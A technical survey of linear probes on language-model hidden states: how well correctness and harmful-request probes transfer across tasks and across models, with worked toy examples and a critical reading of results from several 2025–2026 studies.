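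Zhang and colleagues also found signs of correctness before the answer appeared. On MATH, a probe's accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of a chunk and was about 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. But the accuracy, precision and recall of their main MATH probe imply that roughly 70% of the test answers were correct, so always predicting "correct" would do at least as well as the early probe. AUROC, a better measure than accuracy here, also rises toward the end of the chunk.

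They suggest that models acquire this information when they learn to write long chains of thought, because a probe on the ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse on MATH. But that probe had at most about 1,000 training examples, one per problem, while the reasoning model's probe had 6,259, so some of the gap may come from the amount of data.

### Results on other tasks

Correctness probes can also read a hidden state before the model has written anything. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded the state at the last token of each question and then let the model answer. They averaged the states for questions the model got right (μ₊) and for those it got wrong (μ₋), and scored a new state h by how far it lies along the line between the two averages:

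w = μ₊ − μ₋

score = w · (h − (μ₊ + μ₋)/2) / ‖w‖

They trained this probe on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions. They then applied it to questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, to single arithmetic operations ("What is 927 plus 855?") and to GSM8K.

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models both a question and an answer, and used a probe to classify the answer as right or wrong. They trained the probe on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They then applied it to SciQ (science questions), CommonsenseQA, FEVER (factual claims) and HaluEval, which combines a question and a passage with an answer that may be made up.

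The table also includes *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, in which Mehrafarin and Konstas predict whether patching a hidden state into another run will lead the model to the right answer. Every probe in the table is applied only to the model it was trained on.

| Study | Trained on | Applied to | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GSM8K | MATH | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.80 |
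| Zhang and colleagues | MATH | GSM8K | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.83 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MATH | GSM8K | QwQ-32B | 0.55 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MATH | AIME | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.76 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MATH | KnowLogic | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.63 |
| Zhang and colleagues | KnowLogic | MATH | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.74 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | TriviaQA | Cities | Six models, 7 to 70 billion parameters | 0.73–0.88 |
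| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | TriviaQA | Olympic medals | Same six | 0.59–0.77 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | TriviaQA | Single arithmetic operations | Same six | 0.78–0.86 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | TriviaQA | GSM8K | Same six | 0.50–0.60 |
| Cho and colleagues | TruthfulQA | SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER (average) | Eight models, up to 7 billion parameters | 0.39–0.66 |
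| Cho and colleagues | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Range over models | 0.18–0.47 |
| Cho and colleagues | Three datasets together | A dataset left out (average) | Five instruction-tuned models | 0.73–0.91 |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | One of 25 tasks | Another of the 25 (average) | LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.66 |
| Mehrafarin and Konstas | One of 25 tasks | Another of the 25 (average) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.63 |

### Why some probes transfer and others fail

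Probes tend to transfer between similar tasks. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a probe trained on GSM8K does nearly as well on MATH as MATH's own probe, and a probe trained on MATH does just as well on GSM8K as GSM8K's own. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) also finds transfer between GSM8K and OlympiadBench's competition problems, and *Reasoning Theater* (2026) finds it from MMLU to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. But similar tasks don't guarantee transfer, since in QwQ-32B the probe trained on MATH was close to chance on GSM8K.

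A probe can also score low because correctness on the target task is hard to predict. The KnowLogic probe did better on all three math datasets (0.74 to 0.81) than on new KnowLogic puzzles (0.67). KnowLogic is multiple-choice, so a model can pick the right option after faulty reasoning, and no probe can predict lucky guesses. The MATH probe scored 0.63 on KnowLogic, only 0.04 below the probe trained on KnowLogic itself.

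A probe can have a high AUROC and still be poorly calibrated. When Zhang and colleagues applied the MATH probe to AIME, it ranked answers almost as well as AIME's own probe (AUROC 0.76 against 0.80), but its calibration error was 0.28 instead of 0.10. This is probably because 77% of the answers in the probe's training data were right, while the published scores for the AIME test imply that only about 12% were right there. If the probe were used for early exit on AIME with the threshold chosen on MATH, it would probably stop at many wrong answers, but Zhang and colleagues tried early exit only on MATH, with a probe trained on MATH. The AIME scores come from just 30 problems, so small differences between them mean little.

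#### Before or after the reasoning

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the poor transfer to GSM8K as a sign that models represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently. Their results don't fit this well, because the TriviaQA probe did as well on single arithmetic operations as on most of the factual questions. It failed on word problems with several steps. The researchers prompted the models to give the result alone, and the models then got only 11 to 44% of the GSM8K problems right.

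This may be largely because the probes read the hidden state at different times. Zhang and colleagues' KnowLogic probe scored 0.77 on GSM8K, but it read the states after the model had written out its reasoning and reached an answer. By then the hidden state can reflect whether the steps agreed with one another, or whether the model had reached the same result twice. Such signs could be common to logic puzzles and math problems, but they don't yet exist at the end of the question. However, the two studies also used different models and probes, so measuring the effect of timing would require applying the same probe design at both points in one model.

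The hidden states contained some information about success on GSM8K before the model began to answer. A direction trained on GSM8K classified 65 to 67% of cases correctly, compared with 50% for the TriviaQA direction. Right and wrong answers seem to have equal weight in these figures. The choice of layer was also part of the problem. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the best layer for TriviaQA, which was layer 76 in Llama 3.3 70B. At layer 32, the same kind of probe scored 0.63 on GSM8K instead of 0.50, although choosing a layer by its results on the test task somewhat inflates the score.

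#### Difficulty as a cue

A probe that reads only the question can't be checking the answer, because the model hasn't given one yet. It may be detecting how hard or unfamiliar the question is for the model. In Mistral 7B, the correctly answered birth-year questions with the highest scores included those about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. Questions that led a model to reply "I don't know" were at the low end of the scale. Familiarity with the names in a question would produce both results, and it would carry over to questions about cities. It reflects what the model knows, but it has little to do with whether a chain of reasoning is sound.

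To test whether a question's text alone was enough to predict correctness, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a logistic regression on text embeddings, which are vectors summarizing the question's content, produced by a separate OpenAI model. On TriviaQA, this text-only baseline beat the hidden-state probe for five of the six models. It transferred much less well to other factual questions, and on arithmetic operations it scored between 0.34 and 0.53. So the hidden states contain a more general signal than this classifier could learn from the text of trivia questions.

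The arithmetic comparison is still a weak test, because a classifier trained on trivia has had little chance to learn which calculations are hard. Multiplying two three-digit numbers is harder than adding them, so a rule based on the operation and the number of digits might do very well and would be a better baseline. Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence, given as a percentage, also predicted its arithmetic errors better than the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.91 compared with 0.84.

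#### The mix of training data

The TruthfulQA results show how poorly a probe can transfer to other tasks when its training examples all share a peculiarity. TruthfulQA's wrong answers are often common misconceptions, so a probe could score well there by learning that popular claims are false. In most other question sets, popular claims are usually true, so the probe would prefer the wrong answers and score below 0.5.

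This may explain the scores on HaluEval. An AUROC of 0.18 means that the probe ranks a wrong answer above a right one 82% of the time, so it is quite informative. Cho and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch of directions. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and its direction was almost at right angles to the TruthfulQA direction (absolute cosine of 0.08). But 0.99 is suspiciously high for a test of truth. True and false answers in HaluEval might differ in length or style, which a probe could detect much more easily than truth. Cho and colleagues left HaluEval out of the averages for the other datasets because it is structured differently.

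Joint training on three datasets raised the average AUROC on the held-out dataset from 0.66 to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and from 0.39 to 0.81 for Mistral-7B, although Mistral's transfer scores were unstable, with a standard deviation of about 0.20. The three GPT-2 models gained at most 0.05. All the small models were untuned base models and all the larger ones were instruction-tuned, so the difference could be due to either size or tuning.

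Cho and colleagues argue that training on several datasets together forces the probe toward a direction that works for all of them. Alternatively, one of the added datasets may resemble the target more than TruthfulQA does, in which case training on that dataset alone would have been enough. Testing every pair of datasets separately would distinguish these two explanations. None of the datasets contains math problems, so it is unknown whether joint training would help with GSM8K. A simpler method for ordinary questions is to ask the model whether an answer is true. With Qwen2-7B, this gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95 on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, but 0.48 on TruthfulQA, the only one of the four where reading the hidden states had a large advantage.

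The type of probe probably matters less than the data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the same method, a difference of averages, for both their best and worst transfers. In Cho and colleagues' tests within a dataset, comparing a state with two class averages worked about as well as logistic regression. Averages might still be expected to transfer better, because logistic regression can give weight to a coordinate just to cancel noise, and the noise may be different on another task. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each of their probes on five overlapping sets of questions. The two least similar versions of a probe's weights typically had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference between class averages. They did not compare how well the two transfer.

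### Labeling hidden states by patching

Mehrafarin and Konstas's label describes what a hidden state does in another run, so it depends on an intervention and not only on the text. They gave LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each question with two different instructions, one asking for step-by-step reasoning and the other for the answer alone. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Record the hidden state at every token of the chain of thought, in a late layer (layer 29 for LLaMA and 25 for Qwen in the main results).
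2. Run the prompt that asks for a direct answer, and replace the hidden state at its last token with one of the recorded states.
3. Let the model continue, and compare its answer with the correct one.
4. Label the recorded state "recovering" if the answer is right and "failed" if it is not.

They included chains that had ended in a wrong answer, because a state from such a chain can still produce the right one. The 9,120 questions came from 25 tasks: GSM8K, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts) and 23 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. This gave about 1.8 million labeled states per layer for LLaMA and 2.2 million for Qwen. On average, 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's were recovering.

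A logistic probe then predicted the label from the state. On unseen questions from the same task, the mean AUROC was 0.84 for LLaMA (range 0.71 to 0.92) and 0.80 for Qwen (range 0.52 to 0.93). These scores were not significantly related to the model's performance on the task. LLaMA answered almost none of the Multistep Arithmetic questions correctly without written steps, but the probe for that task reached an AUROC of 0.88.

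Applying each task's probe to the 24 other tasks gives 600 pairs. In both models, 587 of these scored above chance, but most not by much, with averages of 0.66 for LLaMA and 0.63 for Qwen. Transfer was better between tasks of the same reasoning type (0.71 and 0.67) than between tasks of different types (0.65 and 0.62). A state's position in the chain doesn't explain these results, because control probes trained with labels shuffled within each position scored only 0.52 and 0.51 on other tasks.

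Probes generally transferred less well between arithmetic and the other reasoning types than among those other types. In LLaMA, average scores were 0.55 to 0.60 from arithmetic to the other types, 0.55 to 0.63 in the other direction, and 0.62 to 0.75 among the other types. Mehrafarin and Konstas suggest that this is because arithmetic is harder and needs multi-step computation. But the three arithmetic tasks are also the only ones with numbers as answers. The others require a letter, "yes" or "no", or "true" or "false", so the answer format could also cause the difference.

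This is more likely because a hidden state counts as failed if its patched run states no answer. A model that guesses between two possible answers is right about half the time, but in five of the six two-answer tasks, only 13 to 22% of LLaMA's states were recovering. Many of its patched runs must have either given no readable answer or consistently favored the wrong one. To the extent that answers were missing, the probe can succeed by detecting whether the model is about to state an answer, rather than whether the answer is right.

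Qwen's results fit this explanation. On the same six tasks, 46% of its states were recovering, which is close to what guessing would produce, so the label probably separates right answers from wrong ones there. The probes for these tasks average about 0.70 AUROC, compared with 0.83 for Qwen's other tasks. A readiness to write a letter or a "yes" could also be similar across many tasks but different for numbers, which would explain the pattern of transfer. Retraining the probes without the runs that gave no answer would show how much of their signal reflects correctness.

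### Rotating the hidden state toward the answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas also used the labels to change what the model answers. For each question, they averaged the recovering states (c⁺) and the failed states (c⁻) from that question's own chain of thought and combined them into a direction:

d = c⁺ − 0.5c⁻

They then took the last hidden state z of the direct-answer prompt and rotated it to point along d while keeping its length:

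new z = ‖z‖ · d / ‖d‖

They did this once, before the model wrote its first token, then let it continue normally. The table shows the average accuracy over the 25 tasks.

| Condition | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no rotation | 46% | 52% |
| Full chain of thought | 69% | 77% |
| Rotated to the question's own direction, d | 85% | 86% |
| Rotated to the average of its recovering states | 80% | 82% |
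| Rotated to the average of its failed states | 9% | 16% |
| Rotated to the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

Using a separate direction for each question raised LLaMA's accuracy from 46% to 85%. The model wrote 19 tokens per question, about a tenth as many as with a chain of thought. It also correctly answered 64% of the questions it had got wrong both directly and with a chain of thought. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that for most questions there is a direction that leads the model to the correct answer, and that it can get there in fewer tokens than a chain of thought takes.

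Such a direction exists, but building it requires the correct answer, because the answer determines which states count as recovering. LLaMA's chains supply about 185 states per question, and on a multiple-choice question some of them are likely to produce the right letter by accident. A direction averaged from those states may encode little more than the letter. The 85% therefore measures how reliably someone who has the answer can push the model toward it, not how many of the questions the model could solve by itself.

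Qwen's results on Causal Judgement, a task with yes-or-no answers, strengthen this concern. The probe for that task scored 0.52, so it detected almost nothing common to recovering states across questions. Yet rotating each state to a direction specific to its question raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. Both results would occur if the direction encoded "yes" for some questions and "no" for others.

The task averages support the same conclusion. If the directions contained a general instruction for solving a kind of task, averaging them over the task's questions should preserve it and mostly cancel out information about individual answers. But the averaged directions didn't improve accuracy overall, even on the questions used to build them. In Qwen, applying one task's average to another task lowered accuracy in 465 of 600 pairs, by an average of 18 points in those pairs. Mehrafarin and Konstas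 also trained a regression to predict a question's direction from the direct-answer prompt, without using the correct answer, but it didn't improve accuracy either.

Two arithmetic tasks are an exception. The average direction raised LLaMA's accuracy from 9% to 32% on GSM8K and from 0% to 48% on Multistep Arithmetic, and Qwen improved by similar amounts. On these tasks, the rotation probably makes the model start a calculation and write out some of the steps, despite the instruction to give only the answer. With each task's own direction, LLaMA wrote 39 tokens per question on GSM8K and 55 on Multistep Arithmetic. In one example, someone with $21 receives half of another person's $100. LLaMA's direct answer was 121, but after the rotation it wrote "$21 + $50 = $71".

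One could separate the two effects by building directions from states that lead to a particular wrong answer and counting how often the rotation produces that answer. If it appeared about as often as the right answer does with the original directions, the directions would mainly encode whichever answer the researcher chose.

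## Probes trained on one model and applied to another

The probes in the previous section were all used on the same model they were trained on. Developers who replace a model with a newer one would like to keep its probes, because training new ones means labeling and recording examples again. Also, if a probe trained on one model's hidden states works on another's, the two models probably arrange the relevant information in a similar way.

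A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of the hidden state. The hidden state has 3,584 coordinates in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a probe trained on one can't be applied to the other. Even if two unrelated models have the same number of coordinates, the weights from one are meaningless in the other, because the coordinates are arbitrary and the same information can lie along different directions.

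### Two models that differ by a rotation

Suppose model A's hidden states have two coordinates. The first is positive if the value in brackets is 5, and the second is positive if the problem multiplies by 4 rather than by 2. Model B contains the same information, but its states are A's states rotated by 90 degrees, so (x, y) becomes (−y, x). A probe trained on A has weights w = (1, 0), so it outputs the first coordinate.

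| Expression | Is the value in brackets 5? | State in A | Probe's score on A | State in B | Probe's score on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2 + 3) × 4 | yes | (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, 2) | −1 |
| (1 + 4) × 2 | yes | (2, −1) | 2 | (1, 2) | 1 |
| (2 + 6) × 4 | no | (−2, 1) | −2 | (−1, −2) | −1 |
| (3 + 4) × 2 | no | (−2, −1) | −2 | (1, −2) | 1 |

The probe's AUROC is 1.0 on A and 0.5 on B (counting a tie as half), because on B it detects the multiplier. B still encodes what the probe detects on A, though, and a new probe with the weights (0, 1) would detect it perfectly.

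*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) reports that ordinary probes moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B performed at chance level, even though the two models have the same width and number of layers.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, report a similar failure between Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which both have 8,192 coordinates. The models reasoned through moral questions in four written steps. Another language model then divided 100 points for each step among five ethical frameworks, such as act utilitarianism and Kantian deontology. A linear probe predicted this division y from the hidden state at the step's last token. The score for a prediction ŷ was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction:

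D = Σ y log(y / ŷ)

Probes tested on the model they were trained on scored 0.123 (Llama) and 0.137 (Qwen), where lower is better. A baseline that used only the step number (1 to 4) scored 0.159 and 0.165. Probes moved from one model to the other scored about 0.182 in both directions, worse than the baseline. If Huang and colleagues moved the weights directly, as the equal widths allow, the toy example predicts this result. The result would then be no evidence that the two models represent ethical frameworks differently. The best layers also differed widely (63 of 81 in Llama and 17 of 81 in Qwen), so choosing the layer is a separate problem from matching the coordinates.

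### From a base model to its successors

Models descended from the same base model are more likely to share coordinates, because further training starts from the same weights. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes for harmful requests. He trained each probe on a base model and applied it unchanged to the developer's instruction-tuned chat version of that model and to a distilled reasoning model. DeepSeek had made the distilled model by training the same base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its larger R1 model.

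The training set, XSTest, has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming words. For example, it pairs "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos averaged the hidden states over the last eight tokens of each prompt and always tested the probe on a type of prompt left out of its training. He also measured how far the direction from the average safe state to the average unsafe state had turned between the base model and its successor.

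| Base model | Successor | Angle | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
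| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, from OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. These figures slightly understate what the probe lost, because safe and unsafe prompts were easier to separate in every successor than in its base model. In all eight cases, the base probe's AUROC was lower than that of the successor's own probe, by 0.006 to 0.033.

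The turning isn't specific to harmfulness. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and they turned by similar amounts under distillation. He also looked at successors trained only by reinforcement learning, but their hidden states had barely changed (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998), so this comparison doesn't test whether a probe still works after the hidden states change.

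#### Why the loss is smaller than the angle suggests

Tsatsos compared the results with a simple geometric prediction. Suppose that the probe's scores for each class follow a bell curve with spread σ, and that the two averages lie d′σ apart. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one then has the average d′σ and the spread σ√2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

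AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), so d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If each class forms a round cloud, the best probe for the successor points along the successor's own class direction. A base probe at an angle θ to that direction has the same spread of scores, but the averages are closer together by a factor of cos θ. It should therefore keep this share of the separation d′:

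share kept = cos θ

The distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an AUROC of 0.881 with its own probe, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.67. The cosine of 34.9° is 0.82, so the base probe should keep a d′ of 1.37, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.83. Even the full predicted 18% loss in separation would lower AUROC by only 0.05, because AUROC changes slowly near the top of its range.

The actual AUROC was 0.875, and the other distilled models also did better than predicted. Their base probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, against a predicted 82 to 86%. Tsatsos points out that moving a hidden state at right angles to a probe's weights doesn't change the probe's score, so some of the turning may not affect it. However, this is also true of round clouds, where the cosine formula holds exactly. The loss can be smaller than predicted only if the part of the class difference that the base probe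 misses is of little use to the successor's own probe.

Suppose the classes differ by (1, 0) in the base model and by (1, 0.6) in the successor, a turn of 31°. The base probe uses only the first coordinate, so if that coordinate has a spread of 1, the probe's separation is 1 in both models. If the second coordinate also has a spread of 1, the successor's best probe has a separation of √(1² + 0.6²) = 1.17, and the base probe achieves 86% of that, which is the cosine of 31°. If the second coordinate instead has a spread of 3, the angle is still 31°, but the best probe's separation is only √(1² + 0.2²) = 1.02, and the base probe achieves 98% of it.

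Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory. It is based on four distilled models, and for the instruction-tuned models the share kept was higher than predicted in two cases and lower in two. The successors' own probes also had thousands of coordinates but at most 450 training prompts, so they probably didn't reach the best possible separation. That would make the share kept look larger.

#### The text-only comparison and false alarms

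To check whether the probes were detecting more than vocabulary, Tsatsos trained classifiers on the prompt text alone. The best one, which used short sequences of characters, scored 0.728 on XSTest, and the base models' probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher. On OR-Bench, the margin ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. Llama-3.1-8B's probe scored 0.669 there, compared with 0.640 for the text classifier.

At its default cut-off, each base probe flagged 0 to 3% of ordinary instructions as harmful and 59 to 81% of toxic prompts. But it also flagged 29 to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68% of these harmless prompts. The scores had shifted, but their order stayed much the same. Reusing such a probe therefore requires setting a new cut-off with some labeled examples from the new model.

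### Learned maps between models

Unrelated models need a translation between their hidden states. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned one from ordinary text without any labels for the property of interest. They ran the same text through two models from the same family and trained two affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), one in each direction:

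up(h_A) ≈ h_B and down(h_B) ≈ h_A

The training loss is the mean squared error of both maps, plus a penalty if a state doesn't return to where it started after a round trip:

loss = ‖up(h_A) − h_B‖² + ‖down(h_B) − h_A‖² + α‖down(up(h_A)) − h_A‖² + α‖up(down(h_B)) − h_B‖²

To use A's probe on B, one maps B's hidden state into A's space and applies the probe there. If the map is down(h_B) = M h_B + m, the score is:

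w · (M h_B + m) + b = (Mᵀw) · h_B + (w · m + b)

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe for B with weights Mᵀw. In the toy example, the map from B to A takes (p, q) to (q, −p), and Mᵀw is (0, 1), the correct probe for B.

Chen and colleagues transferred probes from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to a 160-million-parameter one. The transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model, on average across eight binary text-classification tasks. This is a favorable case because the two models have the same tokenizer and training data.

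A map from one model's hidden states to another's can't supply information that the first model lacks. Chen and colleagues mapped hidden states from GPT-2 Small into GPT-2 Medium and used the larger model to finish the computation. The average prediction loss was 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 Small's own loss (3.07) and clearly worse than GPT-2 Medium's (2.77).

They also used sparse autoencoders, which describe a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set, to examine which kinds of information carry over best. They rewrote sentences to keep the structure but change the content, turning "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" into "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". A feature that stayed active in all versions, such as one for the last comma in a list, counted as structural, and the rest counted as semantic. Structural features carried over more consistently than semantic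 ones, which tended to carry over either well or badly. A feature for bracket depth would presumably count as structural, so a map that works well for notation may work less well for the values.

#### Reading and steering across model families

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, carried probes between models from three different families: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted affine maps on 12,800 Wikipedia sentences and half-sentences, using ridge regression. Their probes belong to a family of directions that they calculated directly instead of training:

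w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two class averages, Σ describes how much the hidden states vary within a class, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ makes the probe give less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot for unrelated reasons. A very large λ gives Δμ itself.

They also steered the models by adding directions to the hidden state. Probes and steering directions need different formulas when they move from A to B:

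probe: w_B = Mᵀ w_A, where M maps B's states to A's

steering direction: δ_B = N δ_A, where N maps A's states to B's

For a pure rotation, as in the toy example, the two formulas give the same result. Suppose instead that B stores (x + y, y) where A stores (x, y). A probe reads x in B by subtracting the second coordinate from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), whereas increasing x means adding (1, 0).

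Sadeghi and Becker tested two properties, whether an answer to a question is true and whether a review is positive. They measured how much of the target's own above-chance AUROC a carried probe keeps:

share kept = (AUROC of the carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of the target's own probe − 0.5)

Across all 12 combinations of property, source model and target model, probes transferred from the source kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance score (chance being 0.5) of the target's own probes. The targets' own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, so the transferred probes must have scored about 0.87 to 0.94. The loss looks larger on the d′ scale, where transferred probes kept 65 to 79% of the separation. Transferred steering directions kept 44 to 93% of their effect. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the steering direction kept a smaller share than the probe did.

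The tendency is consistent, but nine of the 12 combinations were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The maps may also account for some of the loss, since they explained 48 to 70% of the variance in hidden states on neutral text but only 13 to 47% on the texts used to test the two properties.

Within a single model, the best probe for reading truthfulness was not the best direction for steering it. The probe had only 21 to 64% of the effect of Δμ when both disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. A probe that works well on a second model therefore doesn't show that the second model uses the information along that direction.

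#### Combining several layers

These maps connect one layer with one other layer. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let each target layer draw on all the source layers. Their method, MATCHA, gives each target layer ℓ a learned query vector q_ℓ and calculates a key vector k_j from the state h_j at each source layer. It then mixes the source layers with weights that depend on the prompt:

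α_ℓj = softmax over j of (q_ℓ · k_j / √d)

mixed state for layer ℓ = Σ_j α_ℓj h_j

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. A projection and a small nonlinear network then turn each mixed state into a state of the target model. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, each target layer typically drew on a band of neighboring source layers, and restricting each one to a single source layer made the reconstruction less accurate. Sudakov and colleagues also used the map to apply a probe for hallucinations (made-up answers) to models the probe wasn't trained on. The probe worked better with this map than with the older maps they tested.

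The nonlinear network makes such a result harder to interpret, because it can do part of the computation itself, as a nonlinear probe can. If the source model stores only copies of two bits and the target model stores their XOR, the network could learn to compute the XOR while reconstructing the target's states. The target's probe would then find the XOR in the mapped states, even though the source model never computed it.

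### Shared reference examples

Bakker and Louizos avoid learning a map. They choose a fixed set of k texts, called anchors, run them through every model, and describe each new hidden state by its angles to the anchors' states. For a text x, they first join the hidden states from all layers into one long vector g(x). The description of x is then:

R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a₁)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k))]

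angle(u, v) = arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖))

R(x) has k numbers whatever the model's width or depth, so a probe trained on these numbers for one model can produce a score for any other. The new model only has to process the anchors once, without labels.

In the toy example, suppose that two anchor texts have the states (1, 0) and (0, 1) in model A. In model B, their states are (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The angles are then the same in both models:

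| Expression | Is the value in brackets 5? | Angle to anchor 1, in A and B | Angle to anchor 2, in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2 + 3) × 4 | yes | 27° | 63° |
| (1 + 4) × 2 | yes | 27° | 117° |
| (2 + 6) × 4 | no | 153° | 63° |
| (3 + 4) × 2 | no | 153° | 117° |

A probe that outputs "yes" if the first angle is below 90° works on both models. This depends on the models differing only by a rotation, perhaps with every state scaled by the same factor. If B also stretched its first coordinate tenfold, the first angle for "(2 + 3) × 4" would rise from 27° to 79°. Real models can differ in such ways, so experiments are needed to check whether the angles are similar enough.

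Bakker and Louizos tested three kinds of task, with 300 or 600 anchors. For trivia, the probe used the state just before the model answered a multiple-choice question to predict which option was correct. For safety, it predicted whether another model would label the reply unsafe. For MATH, it used the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether the final answer would be right. Each transferred score is an average over target models, using the source probe that did best on the other available models.

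| Dataset | Task | Target's own ordinary probe | Target's own anchored probe | Transferred anchored probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | Trivia | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| MMLU, two options | Trivia | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| SciQ, two options | Trivia | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails | Safety | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | Safety | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| MATH-500 | Math | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

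Describing a state by its angles loses little information and helps on MATH. Transferred probes kept 85 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC for these three kinds of task. On MATH, they did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the target model. To test how probes handle an update to the same model, Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on refusals. Anchored probes held up better than ordinary ones.

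#### Transfer failures despite a good native probe

The low average on TruthfulQA comes mainly from one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Its own probe worked well, but probes from all the other models scored near chance on it. It was the least accurate of the six models on these questions, and across the trivia datasets, probes generally transferred better to models that answered more accurately.

A likely explanation is that the transferred probe detects which option the model is about to choose. Probes for the model's own choice transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.983 to 0.999. Such a probe would seem to detect the correct answer on an accurate model, because the model usually chooses it, but would predict correctness only at chance on a model that mostly guesses. Transfer between Llama models fits this explanation too. A probe trained on the 1-billion-parameter model scored 0.948 on the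 70-billion-parameter model, although the small model's own probe reached only 0.682 on the small model. Scoring the transferred probes only on questions that the target model gets wrong would test the explanation directly.

The other clear failure is on MATH, where Bakker and Louizos's probes had an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.53 on GPT-OSS-20B, a model not used to develop them. Probes trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785, so its hidden states did contain information about whether the solution would be correct. Trivia probes transferred well to the same model. Bakker and Louizos note that GPT-OSS was the only mixture-of-experts model in this test (each token passes through only some of its feed-forward networks), but they can't separate the effect of this from that of other differences. GPT-OSS also writes out its reasoning before its solution, so its first 128 tokens may be a different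 kind of text from those of the source models.

Safety probes had mixed results on models outside the original six. The AUROC on Toxic-chat was 0.876 for OLMo-3-7B but 0.669 for GPT-OSS. The BeaverTails scores were lower still, but only 1 to 5% of these models' replies were unsafe, so the estimates are very uncertain.

#### A baseline that ignores the second model

Most of these labels are nearly the same for every model. A harmful request is harmful whichever model receives it, and a difficult MATH problem is difficult for most models. A probe could therefore succeed on the second model by detecting the problem's difficulty, which was already a concern for transfer between tasks within one model. The anchors may make this easier, because a solution's angles to 300 other MATH problems could indicate its topic, and some topics are harder than others.

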